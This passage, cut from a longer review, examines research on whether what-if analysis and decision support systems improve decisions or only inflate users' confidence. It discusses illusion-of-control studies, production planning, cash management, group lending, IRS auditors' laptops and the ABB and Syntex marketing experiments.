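Here, however, having had control made participants more willing to rely on the model, which was the better method. When they chose how to make the next ten predictions, 30% of those who had previously had control handed the task entirely to the model, compared with 12% of those who had not. This is probably because they had started from a good model's predictions and usually stayed close to them. A what-if tool without a recommendation also gives users control, but they supply the starting point, which may be a poor plan.

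That does not explain the results of the MBA students, who saw a good recommendation and could depart from it as much as they wished. People with the same freedom in the maths task did well. In the first study, none of them had an average error above 28 percentiles. One difference is that each student's score in the maths task is a separate problem, so a bad change to one prediction does not affect the next. In production planning, a departure from the rule changes the workforce and stock at the start of the next period, which can make it expensive to return to the rule. The MBA students also saw numbers from the what-if screen, which could make the rule look like a mistake.

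### Showing how the model works

Some people might reject a model because they do not understand it. To test this, Bohlen and colleagues showed about half of their 280 participants graphs of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected predicted bicycle rentals. Such graphs are a static summary that the reader cannot query. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the graphs used it, compared with 60% of those who did not, a difference that was not significant.

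Average errors were slightly lower with the graphs, at 109 bicycles compared with 116, but this difference was not significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect this small reliably. Their study therefore cannot rule out a modest benefit from the graphs, but a benefit as large as that of adjustment is unlikely.

They suggest that explanations might work better with what-if analysis, in which people change the inputs and watch the predictions respond, but they did not test this. Their adjustment condition let people change the model's answer directly. People could use that to correct what looked like an error, but a what-if question may help them learn whether it is an error.

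Control had its usual benefit in this study, but the people with the most freedom were still off by an average of 100 bicycles. The researchers had told everyone that the model was off by an average of 80.

### The option nobody tries

Someone who never follows a rule cannot see what it would have achieved. A planner who spends $6.6 million knows that figure, but cannot tell that it is bad without knowing the cost under the rule.

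People who underestimate a decision rule may never try it, so underestimates can last longer than overestimates. Suppose a rule would save each of ten planners $1 million a year. Five expect it to save $3 million and five expect it to lose $1 million, so their average estimate is correct. The optimists try the rule and lower their estimates to $1 million, while the pessimists avoid it and learn nothing. The average estimate falls to zero, even though half the planners have used the rule successfully.

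Urging the pessimists to try the rule briefly would not necessarily help. In the factory with 525 workers, following it for two periods cost $1.3 million, and the benefits come later. A planner who stopped then would see only the costs and draw the wrong conclusion. A fair comparison has to run long enough to recover the initial costs, or be based on a calculation of what would have happened if the planner had followed the rule from the beginning.

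The 1995 experiment supplied the missing comparison with a decision rule. The researchers could calculate it easily because they knew the cost formula and, in a simulated task, could apply the rule to the same demand. The comparison is even easier in forecasting, where researchers can measure the person's error and the model's error against the same actual test score or rental figure. A company could run a rule on last year's orders and compare the resulting cost with what its planners spent. It would have to start from the stock and workforce that the factory actually had, and assume that customers would have ordered the same amounts under a different plan. If late deliveries had driven some customers away, last year's orders would already reflect the planners' decisions, and the comparison could make the rule look better or worse than it should.

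## Experiments on why trying scenarios raises confidence

What-if analysis may raise confidence because people enter the scenarios themselves, which is a form of active involvement, or because seeing good results makes success easier to imagine. In 1996, Davis and colleagues proposed an experiment to separate the two explanations.

### Typing in scenarios or seeing their results

All participants in the proposed experiment would see a decision model and its prediction for one basic scenario. They would then receive the inputs for ten more scenarios, which some would type into the model and others would only read. In each group, some would see the predicted results and others would not. The last two columns of the table show what each explanation predicts.

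| Group | Types in inputs | Sees results | Confidence if typing raises it | Confidence if seeing results raises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Lower | Lower |
| 2 | No | Yes | Lower | Higher |
| 3 | Yes | No | Higher | Lower |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Higher | Higher |

Afterwards, participants would rate their confidence, how involved they had felt and how easily they could imagine a successful outcome. Davis and colleagues planned to recruit at least 60 business students that summer. They seem never to have reported any results.

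Even a completed experiment might not have settled the question. With 60 people, each comparison would have been between two groups of about 30, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. Typing is also a small part of what a what-if user does. The researchers would have supplied all ten scenarios, whereas the lamp seller had to decide which prices were worth trying. A finding that typing made no difference would therefore not have ruled out an effect of thinking up the scenarios.

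The effect of seeing results would also have been hard to interpret because the added confidence might have been justified. A person who knows the predicted costs of ten plans can pick the cheapest, so has good reason to be more confident than someone who knows the cost of only one. The proposal mentions no measure of decision quality, so the experiment could not have shown whether the extra confidence was excessive.

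Some later evidence suggests frequent success can by itself make people feel in control. In two experiments in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, participants rated how much control they had over a light bulb. Those who saw it light up more often felt more control. In the second experiment, with about 100 participants, how often it lit up accounted for roughly half of the variation in ratings. People who felt more control also kept going longer when rewards declined. This fits the idea that a screen full of good results raises confidence, but participants rated their control, so the experiments don't show that success had become easier to imagine.

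### People who build the model

Kahai, Solieri and Felo (1998), in *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, tested involvement in a task closer to real use. In their laboratory experiment, people who took an active part in building the model and entering data had higher expectations of success. So did people who were familiar with running the model and with the decision itself. People's expectations were not associated with how well they decided.

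The way the researchers framed the problem mattered too. A frame is a way of presenting a problem that encourages one alternative over another. For example, a proposal might describe the sales a new warehouse will save but leave out the rent. People expected more success when the frame encouraged the best alternative. Perhaps it reassured them that their first impression agreed with the model's answer. If so, a misleading frame has one advantage, since people have a reason to doubt when the model's answer contradicts their first impression.

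People with higher expectations were more satisfied, in a better mood, and less inclined to think further before deciding. They were also more inclined to refine their existing model than to create another. For the lamp seller, refining might mean trying $25.50 and $26.50. Creating another model might mean asking whether customers respond to price as the spreadsheet assumes, and only that could reveal the expensive mistake. A confident user may therefore keep working on a model without checking the assumption that is wrong.

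This is the most direct evidence that involvement with a decision support system raises expectations. It doesn't show how much of the effect comes from building a model and how much from entering data. Someone who builds a model learns what it contains, and may reasonably trust it more than someone who didn't build it. But if that knowledge had improved people's decisions much, their performance should have risen along with their expectations.

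### Effort without a what-if tool

Effort may also raise confidence even without software. Paese (1988), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Concurrent and Predictive Judgments of Performance*, reported two experiments in which 278 men used baseball statistics to predict the overall performance of 50 to 100 professional players, without receiving feedback. Their confidence rose with effort and experience of the task, but accuracy rose only under some conditions.

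Paese had expected this because people who work harder on a judgement should find more evidence for it. Paese and Sniezek (1991), in *Influences on the appropriateness of confidence in judgment*, returned to the same factors: practice, effort, information and decision making. Paese's explanation differs from Langer's because it doesn't require an illusion of control. Someone predicting a batter's season has no control over it and can become more confident without imagining that he does. He only has to find reasons for his answer faster than reasons against it.

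A what-if session can produce many such reasons. After the lamp seller settles on $26, every other price produces a lower profit and looks like another reason to choose $26. But all the trials rely on the same guess about customers, so the tenth trial adds much less evidence than it appears to.

If one-sided reasons are the problem, asking for reasons on both sides should help. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people questions with two possible answers and had them list reasons for and against each answer before choosing. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much better. A what-if user could similarly look for scenarios in which the favoured plan fails. Whether trying scenarios inflates confidence may therefore depend on which ones people try.

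Paese also found that confidence was lowest among people who had already made decisions based on their judgements, although he had expected decision making to raise it. This counts against the idea that people become surer of a judgement simply by committing to it. The availability of relevant information had only small effects on confidence, but that test had little statistical power, so the result does not show that effort matters more than information, or that typing in scenarios matters more than seeing their results.

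### How well the illusion of control has held up

Davis and Kottemann's interpretation of the what-if experiments relied on Langer's theory, and the evidence for that theory is less secure now than in the 1990s. *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), a meta-analysis by Stefan and David, found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.75. At that size, the average person in the condition meant to produce the illusion would score higher than about 73% of people in the comparison condition. But the studies measured such different things that Stefan and David thought the underlying phenomena might differ too. The average is therefore little evidence about any one cause, such as entering data.

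Of the proposed causes, choice has the weakest experimental support. Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. In the first nine, people who picked their own lottery numbers or chocolates were no more optimistic than people who received theirs at random. The measures were sensitive enough to detect the effect of real control. When some lottery numbers were more likely to win than others, people who chose their numbers bet an average of 25 cents of a 50-cent bonus, compared with 20 cents for people who had no choice. When every number had the same chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

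A difference did appear in four later experiments, which asked people to estimate probabilities. In one, a dollar was in one of three identical boxes. People who chose a box gave it a 35.6% chance of holding the dollar on average, compared with 32.1% for people who received a box at random. Klusowski and colleagues suspected that people's choices revealed beliefs they already held.

Suppose, for example, that 20 people out of 100 think the middle box has a 50% chance, while the other 80 give each box a one-in-three chance. If everyone chooses a box, those 20 all take the middle one, and people's estimates for their own boxes average 36.7%. If a computer hands out the boxes at random, the average is 33.3%. The people who choose look more optimistic, even though choosing hasn't changed anyone's estimates.

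To test this, the last two experiments asked some people for their estimates before they had a box. Of these people, 33% in one experiment and 26% in the other already gave unequal chances, despite instructions that the boxes were equally likely to win. Choosing a box did not raise the chance that people gave to the box they considered most likely to win. Monson and colleagues repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people. Among those who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave unequal estimates, compared with 22.2% of those who had received one. People with more superstitious beliefs were more likely to give unequal estimates.

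Planning experiments could have the same problem. A planner who chooses among several plans will usually take the one that already seemed best, and so will rate it higher than a planner who is given one at random. A researcher would need to know what people thought of each plan before choosing to show that the choice itself raises confidence.

The effect of the order of successes has replicated somewhat better than the effect of choice. In a 1975 experiment, Langer and Jane Roth had people guess 30 coin tosses and secretly arranged for everyone to be right 15 times. Those whose successes came mostly at the beginning thought they were better at guessing. Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the experiment online with 289 people and reported replicating the result with smaller effects. But of the five main comparisons between people with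 early and late successes, only one was significant after correction for multiple tests, and none reached the level of evidence that the researchers had set in advance. The significant comparison was of how many past tosses people thought they had guessed correctly, which depends partly on memory.

What-if users would often see the opposite order, because their first plans tend to be poor and later ones better. If planning worked like coin tossing, this order should make them feel less skilful. But unlike coin guessers, planners can learn from earlier attempts, so a late run of good plans may be a sign of real improvement.

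### Underestimating control

People can also underestimate their control. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, proposed that people simply estimate their control imperfectly. In the experiment that Collins (2016) describes in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, a mouse click worked 0, 15, 85 or 100% of the time. People overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot. At the ends of the scale, errors can only go in those directions, because nobody can estimate less than 0% control or more than 100%.

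This paper's data should be treated with some caution because Francesca Gino, one of its authors, has faced allegations of data fraud in some of her other work. After those allegations, the website Many Co-Authors was set up for her co-authors to record who handled the data in their joint papers. Don Moore wrote there that Gino had handled all the data files for this paper. He also reported a direct replication of the second of its three studies, with largely the same results.

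If the finding is right, production planners may well underestimate their control over costs, since they have a great deal of it. But imperfect estimates alone cannot explain the planning results. A tool can do harm, so its effect can be negative, whereas control cannot fall below zero. If managers had been guessing without bias about a useless tool, about half should have thought it made their plans worse. Yet 39 of the 45 believed it had helped, so something else must have biased their guesses in its favour.

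### Whether involvement changes beliefs or behaviour

Klusowski and colleagues point out that active involvement or familiarity could still cause an illusion of control even if choice does not. There is less evidence on involvement, and it is more mixed. *Active involvement, not illusory control, increases risk taking in a gambling game* reports that, in an experiment with 100 people, physically handling the gambling device led people to take more risk, but not because they felt more in control. Choice did increase their sense of control, contrary to the later and much larger experiments, but did not make them take more risk. *Click’n’Roll* found no evidence of an illusion when people playing for real stakes could take control of how the uncertainty was resolved.

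If involvement can make people bolder without making them feel in control, a questionnaire about confidence could miss its effect. A manager who has spent an hour on scenarios might rate the plan the same as before but commit more money to it. Researchers could test this by letting participants bet on their plans or pay for a second opinion.

It is also difficult to vary involvement alone. According to *Illusions of causality*, a review of research on false beliefs about causes, one of the few direct tests found a stronger illusion when the possible cause was the participant's own behaviour than when it was a neutral event. But the researchers did not report how often the involved participants acted. People trying to get a result may act most of the time. If the result is also common, it will often coincide with their actions by chance, which could produce the illusion whether or not they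 feel personally involved. What-if experiments have a similar problem. A more involved user probably enters more scenarios and therefore sees more good results, so the two explanations from 1996 are hard to separate unless every user sees the same number of good results.

### A reasonable belief that tools help

The managers may have believed in the tool without any illusion of control, because they expected software to be useful. If so, one comparison should change their minds only a little.

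Suppose a manager is 85% sure that the tool helps and thinks that otherwise it makes no difference. Luck and practice matter so much in this task that even someone with a helpful tool has a 40% chance of doing worse with it, compared with 50% if the tool is useless. The manager then does worse with the tool. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives:

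chance that the tool helps = (0.85 × 0.40) / (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.50) = 82%

The bad result lowers the manager's belief by only three percentage points, which is a sensible response to weak evidence. In Davis and Kottemann's experiment, the share of managers who believed in the tool fell from 87% to 80% after they saw their results. The percentages in the example are invented, so the resemblance proves nothing, but the example shows that people can keep a belief after disappointing feedback without being especially resistant to that feedback. The same reasoning could apply to the 1991 experiment, although a belief held by all but one participant would have to be very strong or very widely shared.

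Prior beliefs also affect judgements in simpler tasks. In an online experiment with 150 psychology students, *Beyond mediation* (2025) found that what students expected of a treatment influenced their judgements of whether it worked. Expectations influenced these judgements both directly and by affecting what the students did, and so what evidence they saw. What-if users' expectations may similarly affect the evidence they see if they try only the plans they expect to succeed.

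This account also fits how people responded to feedback about the decision rule. Participants in the 1995 experiment who learned how much better the rule would have done changed both their opinions and their behaviour. People with reasonable prior beliefs should change their minds very little after one noisy comparison and a lot after a large, clear one. If an illusion protected people from evidence in general, the clear feedback should have failed too. However, that feedback was about the rule, not the tool, so participants may have remained somewhat attached to the tool.

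In the study by Kahai and colleagues, people who were more involved expected more success. A general belief that software helps cannot easily explain this, because all the participants were using a decision support system and such a belief should have raised everyone's expectations about equally. Involvement, or something that came with it, seems to have raised them further. Both Langer's explanation and Paese's, in which people who do more work collect more reasons for their own answer, remain possible.

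The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If people start with too much faith in a tool, a company can show them how it has performed compared with planning without it. If they collect one-sided reasons, the company can require them to look for scenarios in which the plan fails. If the effort of entering scenarios raises their confidence, someone else could enter them, although the planner might then learn less about the problem.

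A better experiment would ask people how well they expect to do, both before and after the session. Some would invent and enter their own scenarios in the tool, while each of the others would watch a recording of one user's session and so see the same results. If everyone began confident and stayed confident, prior belief would be enough to explain their confidence. If confidence rose equally in users and watchers, seeing the results would be the likely cause. A larger rise among the users would suggest that inventing and entering scenarios adds to confidence, and the quality of their decisions would show whether the extra confidence was justified.

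## Cash management, group decisions and tax work

Most of the evidence that people overrate what-if tools comes from production planning. Planners there may find it unusually hard to judge their own plans, because a mistake can take several periods to show up in the costs. Studies of cash management, lending and tax audits give some idea of whether people also overrate the tools in other tasks.

### Managing liquid assets

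In *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence* (1993), Melone, McGuire and colleagues had people manage a company's liquid assets (cash and anything it can quickly turn into cash) for 24 periods. All participants could see graphs of how the assets had performed, and half also had an optional what-if tool. The researchers measured confidence in four ways at eight evenly spaced points.

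People with the tool generally did not differ significantly from those without it in performance or confidence. The performance result agrees with the production-planning experiments, but the confidence result does not seem to.

This is only partly a failure to replicate, because Davis and Kottemann asked their 45 managers whether the tool had helped, while Melone and her co-authors measured confidence, which does not necessarily rise when people believe the tool helps.

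The design may also have hidden a real effect. Suppose using the tool raises confidence by 10 percentage points, but only half the people who have it use it. The group's average then rises by only 5 points, which is harder to detect. And if seeing encouraging figures raises confidence, the graphs may have raised it in both groups.

### The best and worst performers

Melone and colleagues did find that the best-performing quarter of the tool group was significantly more confident than the best-performing quarter of the control group. The same was true of the worst-performing quarters.

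If the tool made the worst performers more confident, it could do harm even if average confidence stayed the same. In the invented example below, the tool doesn't change the quality of anyone's plans, and average confidence is 71% with or without it.

| Quarter of planners | Sound plans | Confidence without the tool | Confidence with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Second | 75% | 75% | 67% |
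| Third | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Worst | 40% | 60% | 68% |

Suppose each quarter of the planners produces 100 plans, and the company has time to check only 100, so it checks those of the least confident planners. Without the tool, these are the worst planners, and the checks find 60 flawed plans. With the tool, the least confident planners are those in the third quarter, and the checks find 35. The worst planners' 60 flawed plans then go ahead unchecked, a problem that a study comparing only the averages would have missed.

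The result may instead reflect a difference between the people who perform worst with the tool and those who perform worst without it. If trying scenarios leads some confident people into bad decisions, they will end up in the bottom quarter only when they have the tool. The tool would then have made their decisions worse without changing their confidence. Measuring skill and confidence before giving people the tool would help distinguish the two explanations.

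The difference could also be due to chance. Dividing a group into quarters leaves few people in each, and four measures taken at eight points allow 32 comparisons per quarter. If the researchers tested each comparison separately at the usual 5% level, they should expect one or two significant results per quarter even if no real differences existed.

A later experiment makes the pattern look less general. In *Effects of DSS, modeling, and exogenous factors on decision quality and confidence* (Melone, McGuire and colleagues, 1995), 118 business students planned production, some with a modelling feature. Those with the feature performed better but were no more confident. Confidence and decision quality were strongly correlated in every condition, which makes it unlikely that the worst performers were unusually confident. On average, the students were not overconfident. The researchers noted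 that an earlier study of the same task, with different software, had found the opposite, so the results may depend on the software as much as on the type of decision.

### Measuring the illusion

In both groups of the cash-management experiment, measures of confidence were more inflated with rating scales than with frequency questions. On a rating scale, people might mark how strongly they agree that they are making good decisions. For a frequency question, they might estimate how many of their next ten decisions will make money. An estimate of eight is too high if only five do, but it is much harder to say when a rating of 6 out of 7 is too high, because no success rate corresponds to it.

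Studies that rely on ratings may therefore exaggerate how overconfident people are. This exaggeration cannot explain why one group is more confident than another when both answer the same questions.

In *The reliability and factor analysis validity of a new instrument*, Zakaria, Al-Sagoff and Ali@Ibrahim (2008) tried to develop a standard questionnaire for the illusion of control among what-if users. They gave 26 Malaysian MBA students an Excel version of the production-planning task. The students did not know the cost formula but could see what a plan would cost if their sales forecast was right. The software also rejected unreasonable workforce and production figures, which would have prevented some of the very expensive mistakes that may have distorted the earlier experiments.

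Afterwards the students answered eight questions, mostly about predicting sales, such as whether they could "guess the true sales precisely". According to Zakaria and colleagues, what-if users in the 1994 experiment were more confident that they could control demand. That would be a clear illusion, since nothing a planner enters in the tool affects what customers buy.

Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, was 0.89 out of a possible 1 for six of the eight questions. This high value is unsurprising because several of the questions are near paraphrases of one another, and it does not show that the students were wrong about their forecasts.

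Some of the confident students may have been right that they could predict sales well. Sales started at 2,500 units and changed each period by 100 plus a random amount between −200 and 200. If every amount in that range was equally likely, a student who always added 100 to the last figure would have been off by 100 units on average, or about 4% of initial sales. The software required a sales forecast every period, so the researchers could have compared each student's forecasts with actual sales to check whether the confidence was justified.

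The two questions dropped from the questionnaire asked students how they ranked against everyone else doing the exercise. The answers did not fit well with those to the other six questions, but they are the easiest to check. If the students on average think they did better than 70% of the others, many of them must be mistaken. The remaining six questions measure confidence, and the study cannot show whether the tool inflated it, because all 26 students had the tool.

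### Lending in groups

Companies often leave important decisions to groups, whose members might catch one another's mistakes or make one another overconfident. Mathiyalakan tested a what-if tool on sixteen students who acted as commercial loan officers in groups of three or five. He had chosen students who performed about as well as bank staff when they did the task alone.

Each member first recommended how much to lend an applicant, and the group then negotiated a decision electronically. Everyone saw the applicant's accounts and could pay for ratings of its management, its standing with the bank and its economic outlook. With the what-if tool, they could also enter a loan amount and see a forecast balance sheet and the likelihood of repayment. The students earned a $7 fee plus up to $12 for performance. If an applicant defaulted, they were penalized 25% of the loan.

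| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average final net worth | $174 | $131 |
| "I can predict a loan default accurately", from 1 to 5, before | 3.69 | 3.47 |
| The same statement, afterwards | 3.25 | 2.97 |

The difference in net worth was not significant. Participants' belief that they could predict defaults fell significantly in both conditions. Mathiyalakan concluded that paying for performance and charging for information had prevented an illusion of control.

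The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because every group worked for pay. The fall in the ratings is also weak evidence about the tool, since they fell almost as far without it. The students had probably learned how hard defaults are to predict. Chance partly determined who defaulted, so even an applicant with good ratings and strong accounts could fail to repay.

The experiment also seems to have had only four groups, since sixteen students can form groups of three and five only if there are two of each. The test of net worth is consistent with 112 decisions in each condition, so each group seems to have made 28 decisions with the tool and 28 without. Decisions by the same group are not independent, because one very cautious member could influence all of them. Four groups are too few to rule out a useful gain or a serious loss.

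Marsden and Mathiyalakan (1997) had found much the same in *An Empirical Investigation Into the Relation Between Performance and Perception of Users*, which studied people making loan decisions alone. The what-if tool did not help them, and they judged its value accurately. That experiment also combined performance pay with charges for using the system. Performance pay gives people a reason to judge a tool carefully, but charges may just lead them to enter fewer scenarios. If active involvement raises confidence, entering fewer scenarios could weaken the illusion without careful judgement. A researcher could separate the two effects by varying pay and charges independently.

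Other experiments with groups have had mixed results. Mathiyalakan's review includes one that found more confidence but no better decisions, and another that found better decisions but no more confidence. In a business game reported in *The Impact of Decision Support Systems* (1989), small groups with decision support did not earn significantly more, and the system did not significantly increase their confidence or satisfaction.

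A follow-up, *The Impact of Decision Support Systems* "Revisited", gave groups only the production parts of the same system, and they did better in the second year of play. However, two of the supposedly unaided control groups had built their own decision aids outside the laboratory. If that also happened in the first study, it could have hidden a benefit of the system.

### Tax auditors and their laptops

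The US Internal Revenue Service gave its revenue agents, the accountants who audit tax returns in the field, laptops with a word processor, a spreadsheet, a database and programs for tax work. In *Use and Productivity in Personal Computing*, Brian Pentland (1989) compared a survey of 1,110 agents with a separate sample of completed audits.

The agents believed the laptops made them more effective, though not clearly faster overall. Of those surveyed, 71% said they sometimes or frequently used the computer for things that would be quicker by hand. They seem to have overstated how much they used it. About 81% said they used the spreadsheet, but only about 42% of the agents in the audit sample had used it on any of the audits examined. The sample covered only about four audits per agent, so some may have used the spreadsheet on other audits, but the gap is large.

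In the audit files, no part of the software was associated with shorter audits, and three parts were associated with longer ones. The agents chose when to use the laptops, so this does not show that the laptops slowed anyone down. Suppose a laptop shortens every audit by 10%, from 20 hours to 18 for a simple one and from 60 to 54 for a complex one. Suppose also that agents use it for 40 of 50 complex audits and 10 of 50 simple ones. The audits done with a laptop would then average about 47 hours and the others 28, because most of the laptop audits are complex.

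Pentland repeated the analysis within 16 classes of audit, such as individual returns in a given income range, and got the same basic results. Comparing audits within a class removes the crudest differences between them, but two returns in the same class can still involve very different amounts of work.

Software can also look better than it is because people choose when to use it. Agents assessed more tax per hour in audits where they used the word processor or the program that calculated tax and penalties. Pentland doubted that word processing was the cause, since typing a report does not uncover hidden income. One manager told him that a printed report helped persuade the taxpayer to accept an audit's findings. But taxpayers disputed 10.5% of the audits with word processing and only 4.0% of those done by hand. Pentland's explanation was that agents preferred to type their reports when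 they expected an argument.

He concluded that the computer's value to the agents was mainly symbolic, because it made them look and feel more professional. His measures may be too narrow to support that conclusion. Tax assessed per hour doesn't measure how clear a report is or how many errors it contains, so the agents may have been right that the quality of their work improved. One of his four statements measuring perceived effectiveness was about pride in the work, and people can hardly be mistaken about whether they feel proud.

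The agents' opinions of the laptops also varied. Those who expected laptop use to become compulsory used them more, but felt that this made them less efficient and less effective. This suggests that using a computer does not automatically make people think better of their work.

The study can show how the agents' opinions compare with the records. It is good evidence that the agents overstated their use of the laptops, and it does not support the idea that the laptops saved time. To measure the laptops' effect, the agency could have issued them first to randomly chosen agents, then compared all the audits by agents with and without one, whether or not the agents who had laptops used them. Pentland wrote that random assignment would be better.

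Even that experiment would have tested computers in general rather than what-if analysis, because the agents could have used the spreadsheet to add up columns of figures instead of trying out assumptions. Pentland also warned against treating the agents as decision makers, because most of their work was examining records, researching the law, calculating tax and writing reports.

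## Cases in which decision support improved decisions

In several experiments, people with a decision support system made clearly better decisions than people without one. Most of these experiments used business games or marketing problems. The users were often no more confident than other participants, and some did not notice how much the system had improved their decisions.

### An eight-week business game

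In *Decision Support System Effectiveness* (1988), Sharda, Barr and McDonnell followed two sections of a business strategy course for eight weeks. Teams of three students ran companies in the same simulation game, but only the teams in one section had a decision support system.

The teams with the system made significantly better decisions overall. They also reported looking at more alternatives and were more confident, but neither difference was significant. At first they took longer to decide, but after the third week both sections took about the same time. A short experiment can therefore make a tool look slower than it would be in regular use, which may partly explain why the production planners took longer with theirs.

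Sharda and colleagues gave the system to a whole section rather than to randomly chosen teams. If that section had stronger students or a better teacher, its teams would have done better anyway. Choosing teams at random within each section would avoid this problem, but classmates could then share the system.

### Choosing customers and salespeople

*How and Why Decision Models Influence Marketing Resource Allocations* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues, 2001) describes in detail the marketing experiment that they later published as *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions*. In the experiment, 112 MBA students worked in pairs on two problems that real companies had faced. Every pair had the data in an Excel spreadsheet, and for each problem, a randomly chosen half of the pairs also had a model of the market. The other pairs could have built a what-if model in Excel, so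 the experiment compares a good ready-made model with a spreadsheet, not what-if analysis with unaided decision making.

One problem came from ABB Electric, which sold transformers. The students had to choose 20 of its 88 customers for extra marketing. A sales manager in the case recommended the 20 biggest, while a consultant suggested customers who were undecided between ABB and a competitor. The model estimated how likely each customer was to buy from each supplier, but it did not recommend customers or predict sales.

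The other problem came from Syntex, a drug company that had to decide how many salespeople to employ and how to divide them among seven products. Management planned to add 40 a year and keep the existing proportions. The model calculated the most profitable allocation and showed the expected profit. Students could do what-if analysis by setting limits, such as no more than 200 salespeople for one drug, and seeing how the profit changed. For each product, the calculation was:

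profit = current sales × response × margin − salespeople × cost per salesperson

Syntex's executives estimated the response, which is the factor by which sales would change with a different number of salespeople. For example, the company sold $214.4 million of the drug Naprosyn with about 97 salespeople, and the executives' estimates implied that 145 would raise sales by 26%. At a margin of 70% and a cost of $63,000 per salesperson, the additional 48 salespeople would cost about $3 million and raise profit from $144 million to $180 million.

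Lilien and colleagues scored the students' plans with formulas that they had checked against the two companies' actual results.

| | ABB: extra sales | Syntex: profit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual plan (20 biggest customers, or 40 salespeople a year) | $4.9 million | $241.1 million |
| Pairs with Excel only | $3.2 million | $252.9 million |
| Pairs with the model | $5.1 million | $267.6 million |
| Best plan under the scoring formula | $6.9 million | $276.4 million |

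In both cases, pairs with the model beat pairs with only Excel by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. But the ABB result looks less impressive next to the usual plan of choosing the 20 biggest customers. The pairs with the model did only slightly better than that plan would have, and chance could explain the difference. The pairs with only Excel did much worse than the plan. They had read about the consultant's idea, but had no easy way to tell which customers were undecided. On average, 6.3 of their 20 choices were undecided, compared with 12.8 for the pairs with the model and 6 of the 20 biggest customers. They had given up large customers for smaller ones that were hardly more likely to be undecided.

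In the Syntex case, both groups improved on management's plan. Pairs with only Excel closed about a third of the profit gap between that plan and the best one, and pairs with the model closed three quarters. Lilien and colleagues excluded one pair that wanted to add 1,468 salespeople. The group sizes show that this pair had only Excel, so excluding it probably made the model look less useful than it was.

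The Syntex scores favour the model, because the researchers scored plans with the same response estimates that the model used. Any pair that accepted the model's best allocation would get the highest possible score. The researchers defend this scoring on the grounds that Syntex's actual results over three years closely matched the estimates. This is a good check on the plan Syntex carried out, but it cannot show how the company would have done with a very different one.

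The companies themselves reported gains. Syntex increased its yearly sales by $25 million, or 8%, after using its model to expand and reallocate its sales force. ABB's sales rose by 18% and 12% in the two districts that used its model and fell by 10% in the territory that did not. The industry's transformer sales fell by 15% that year. However, Lilien and colleagues chose these cases from work that had won a prize for outstanding management science. Work on less successful models doesn't win such prizes, so the cases cannot show how much a typical company gains.

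### What users and experts noticed

In the Syntex case, students who had the model were more satisfied with their decisions (3.39 out of 5, compared with 2.91) and found their software more useful (3.96 compared with 3.20). In the ABB case, the model made no significant difference to either rating, although it improved decisions about as much as in the Syntex case.

Only the Syntex model let students do what-if analysis, so a what-if tool seems to have raised both satisfaction and decision quality. The satisfaction questions included whether students were confident that their decision would work out well, so the Syntex students' better opinion of their plans was at least partly justified. The ABB students, by contrast, underrated their model.

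Lilien and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback, since the Syntex model showed the expected profit of each plan. But the model also recommended an allocation, and the two problems were different. To isolate the effect of the profit figures, a study would have to give some students the Syntex model without them, as Lilien and colleagues suggest for future research.

Three senior professors also rated the students' recommendations from 1 to 100 without knowing who had used a model. Their ratings did not distinguish the two groups in either case. The best predictor of a high rating was the number of words in a pair's written justification, and some pairs tended to write more than others in both cases. At Syntex, pairs with the model wrote less, so they probably received less credit for their better plans.

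Like an approver, the professors saw a finished plan and its justification but not how the students had reached it. They also had the case materials and the accompanying software. Access to a model is evidently not enough for reviewers to recognise a better plan.

The professors' failure also casts doubt on some negative results. Lilien and colleagues summarise an experiment by Aldag and Power (1986) in which decision support did not improve the quality of strategic decisions, as judged by three raters. If raters can miss a difference as large as the one at Syntex, such an experiment cannot show that a system is useless.

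### Models that rely on the user's estimates

Two earlier marketing experiments tested the kind of model that John Little proposed in his 1970 article *Models and Managers* and called a "decision calculus". The manager estimates any number that past data cannot supply, such as how much sales would rise if advertising doubled, and the model calculates the consequences. This keeps the manager's decisions consistent with those estimates, but it cannot correct a bad estimate.

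In *An Experimental Study of the Impact of Judgment-Based Marketing Models* (McIntyre, 1982), 96 participants had to allocate advertising, and those with a model earned higher and steadier profits than those without. They were also more confident, although they were no better at predicting sales and no more likely to think that their profits were close to the best possible. *Judgment Based Marketing Decision Models* (Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin, 1979) had reported the opposite result with a model for setting advertising budgets. Participants made worse decisions with the model than before they had it, and using it did not improve their estimates of how the market worked.

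One difference between the tasks could explain the conflict. Advertising continued to affect sales in later periods in the 1979 experiment, but not in McIntyre's. This delayed effect can mislead a manager. Suppose that each $100 of advertising brings in $80 this month and $40 next month, before subtracting its cost. A company that spends $100 every month receives $120 a month from advertising. If the manager stops for one month to test whether it works, that income falls only to $40, because last month's advertising is still having an effect. The company saves $100 and loses only $80 that month, so the manager could wrongly conclude that advertising loses money.

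The drop is $80, so the manager concludes that $100 of advertising brings in $80 and loses money. A model using that estimate will recommend ending all advertising, although every $100 actually brings in $120. Without the delayed effect, the same test would have given the right answer. This resembles the hiring problem in production planning, where the costs of a poor plan appeared only in later periods.

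The delayed effect of advertising is still only a possible explanation for the harm. McIntyre varied the number of areas among which people divided the budget and how much sales fluctuated by chance, but not whether advertising had a delayed effect. The two experiments also used different models. To find out whether the delay caused the harm, a researcher would have to give people the same model in two markets that differed only in whether there was a delay.

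### Accurate and less accurate forecasts

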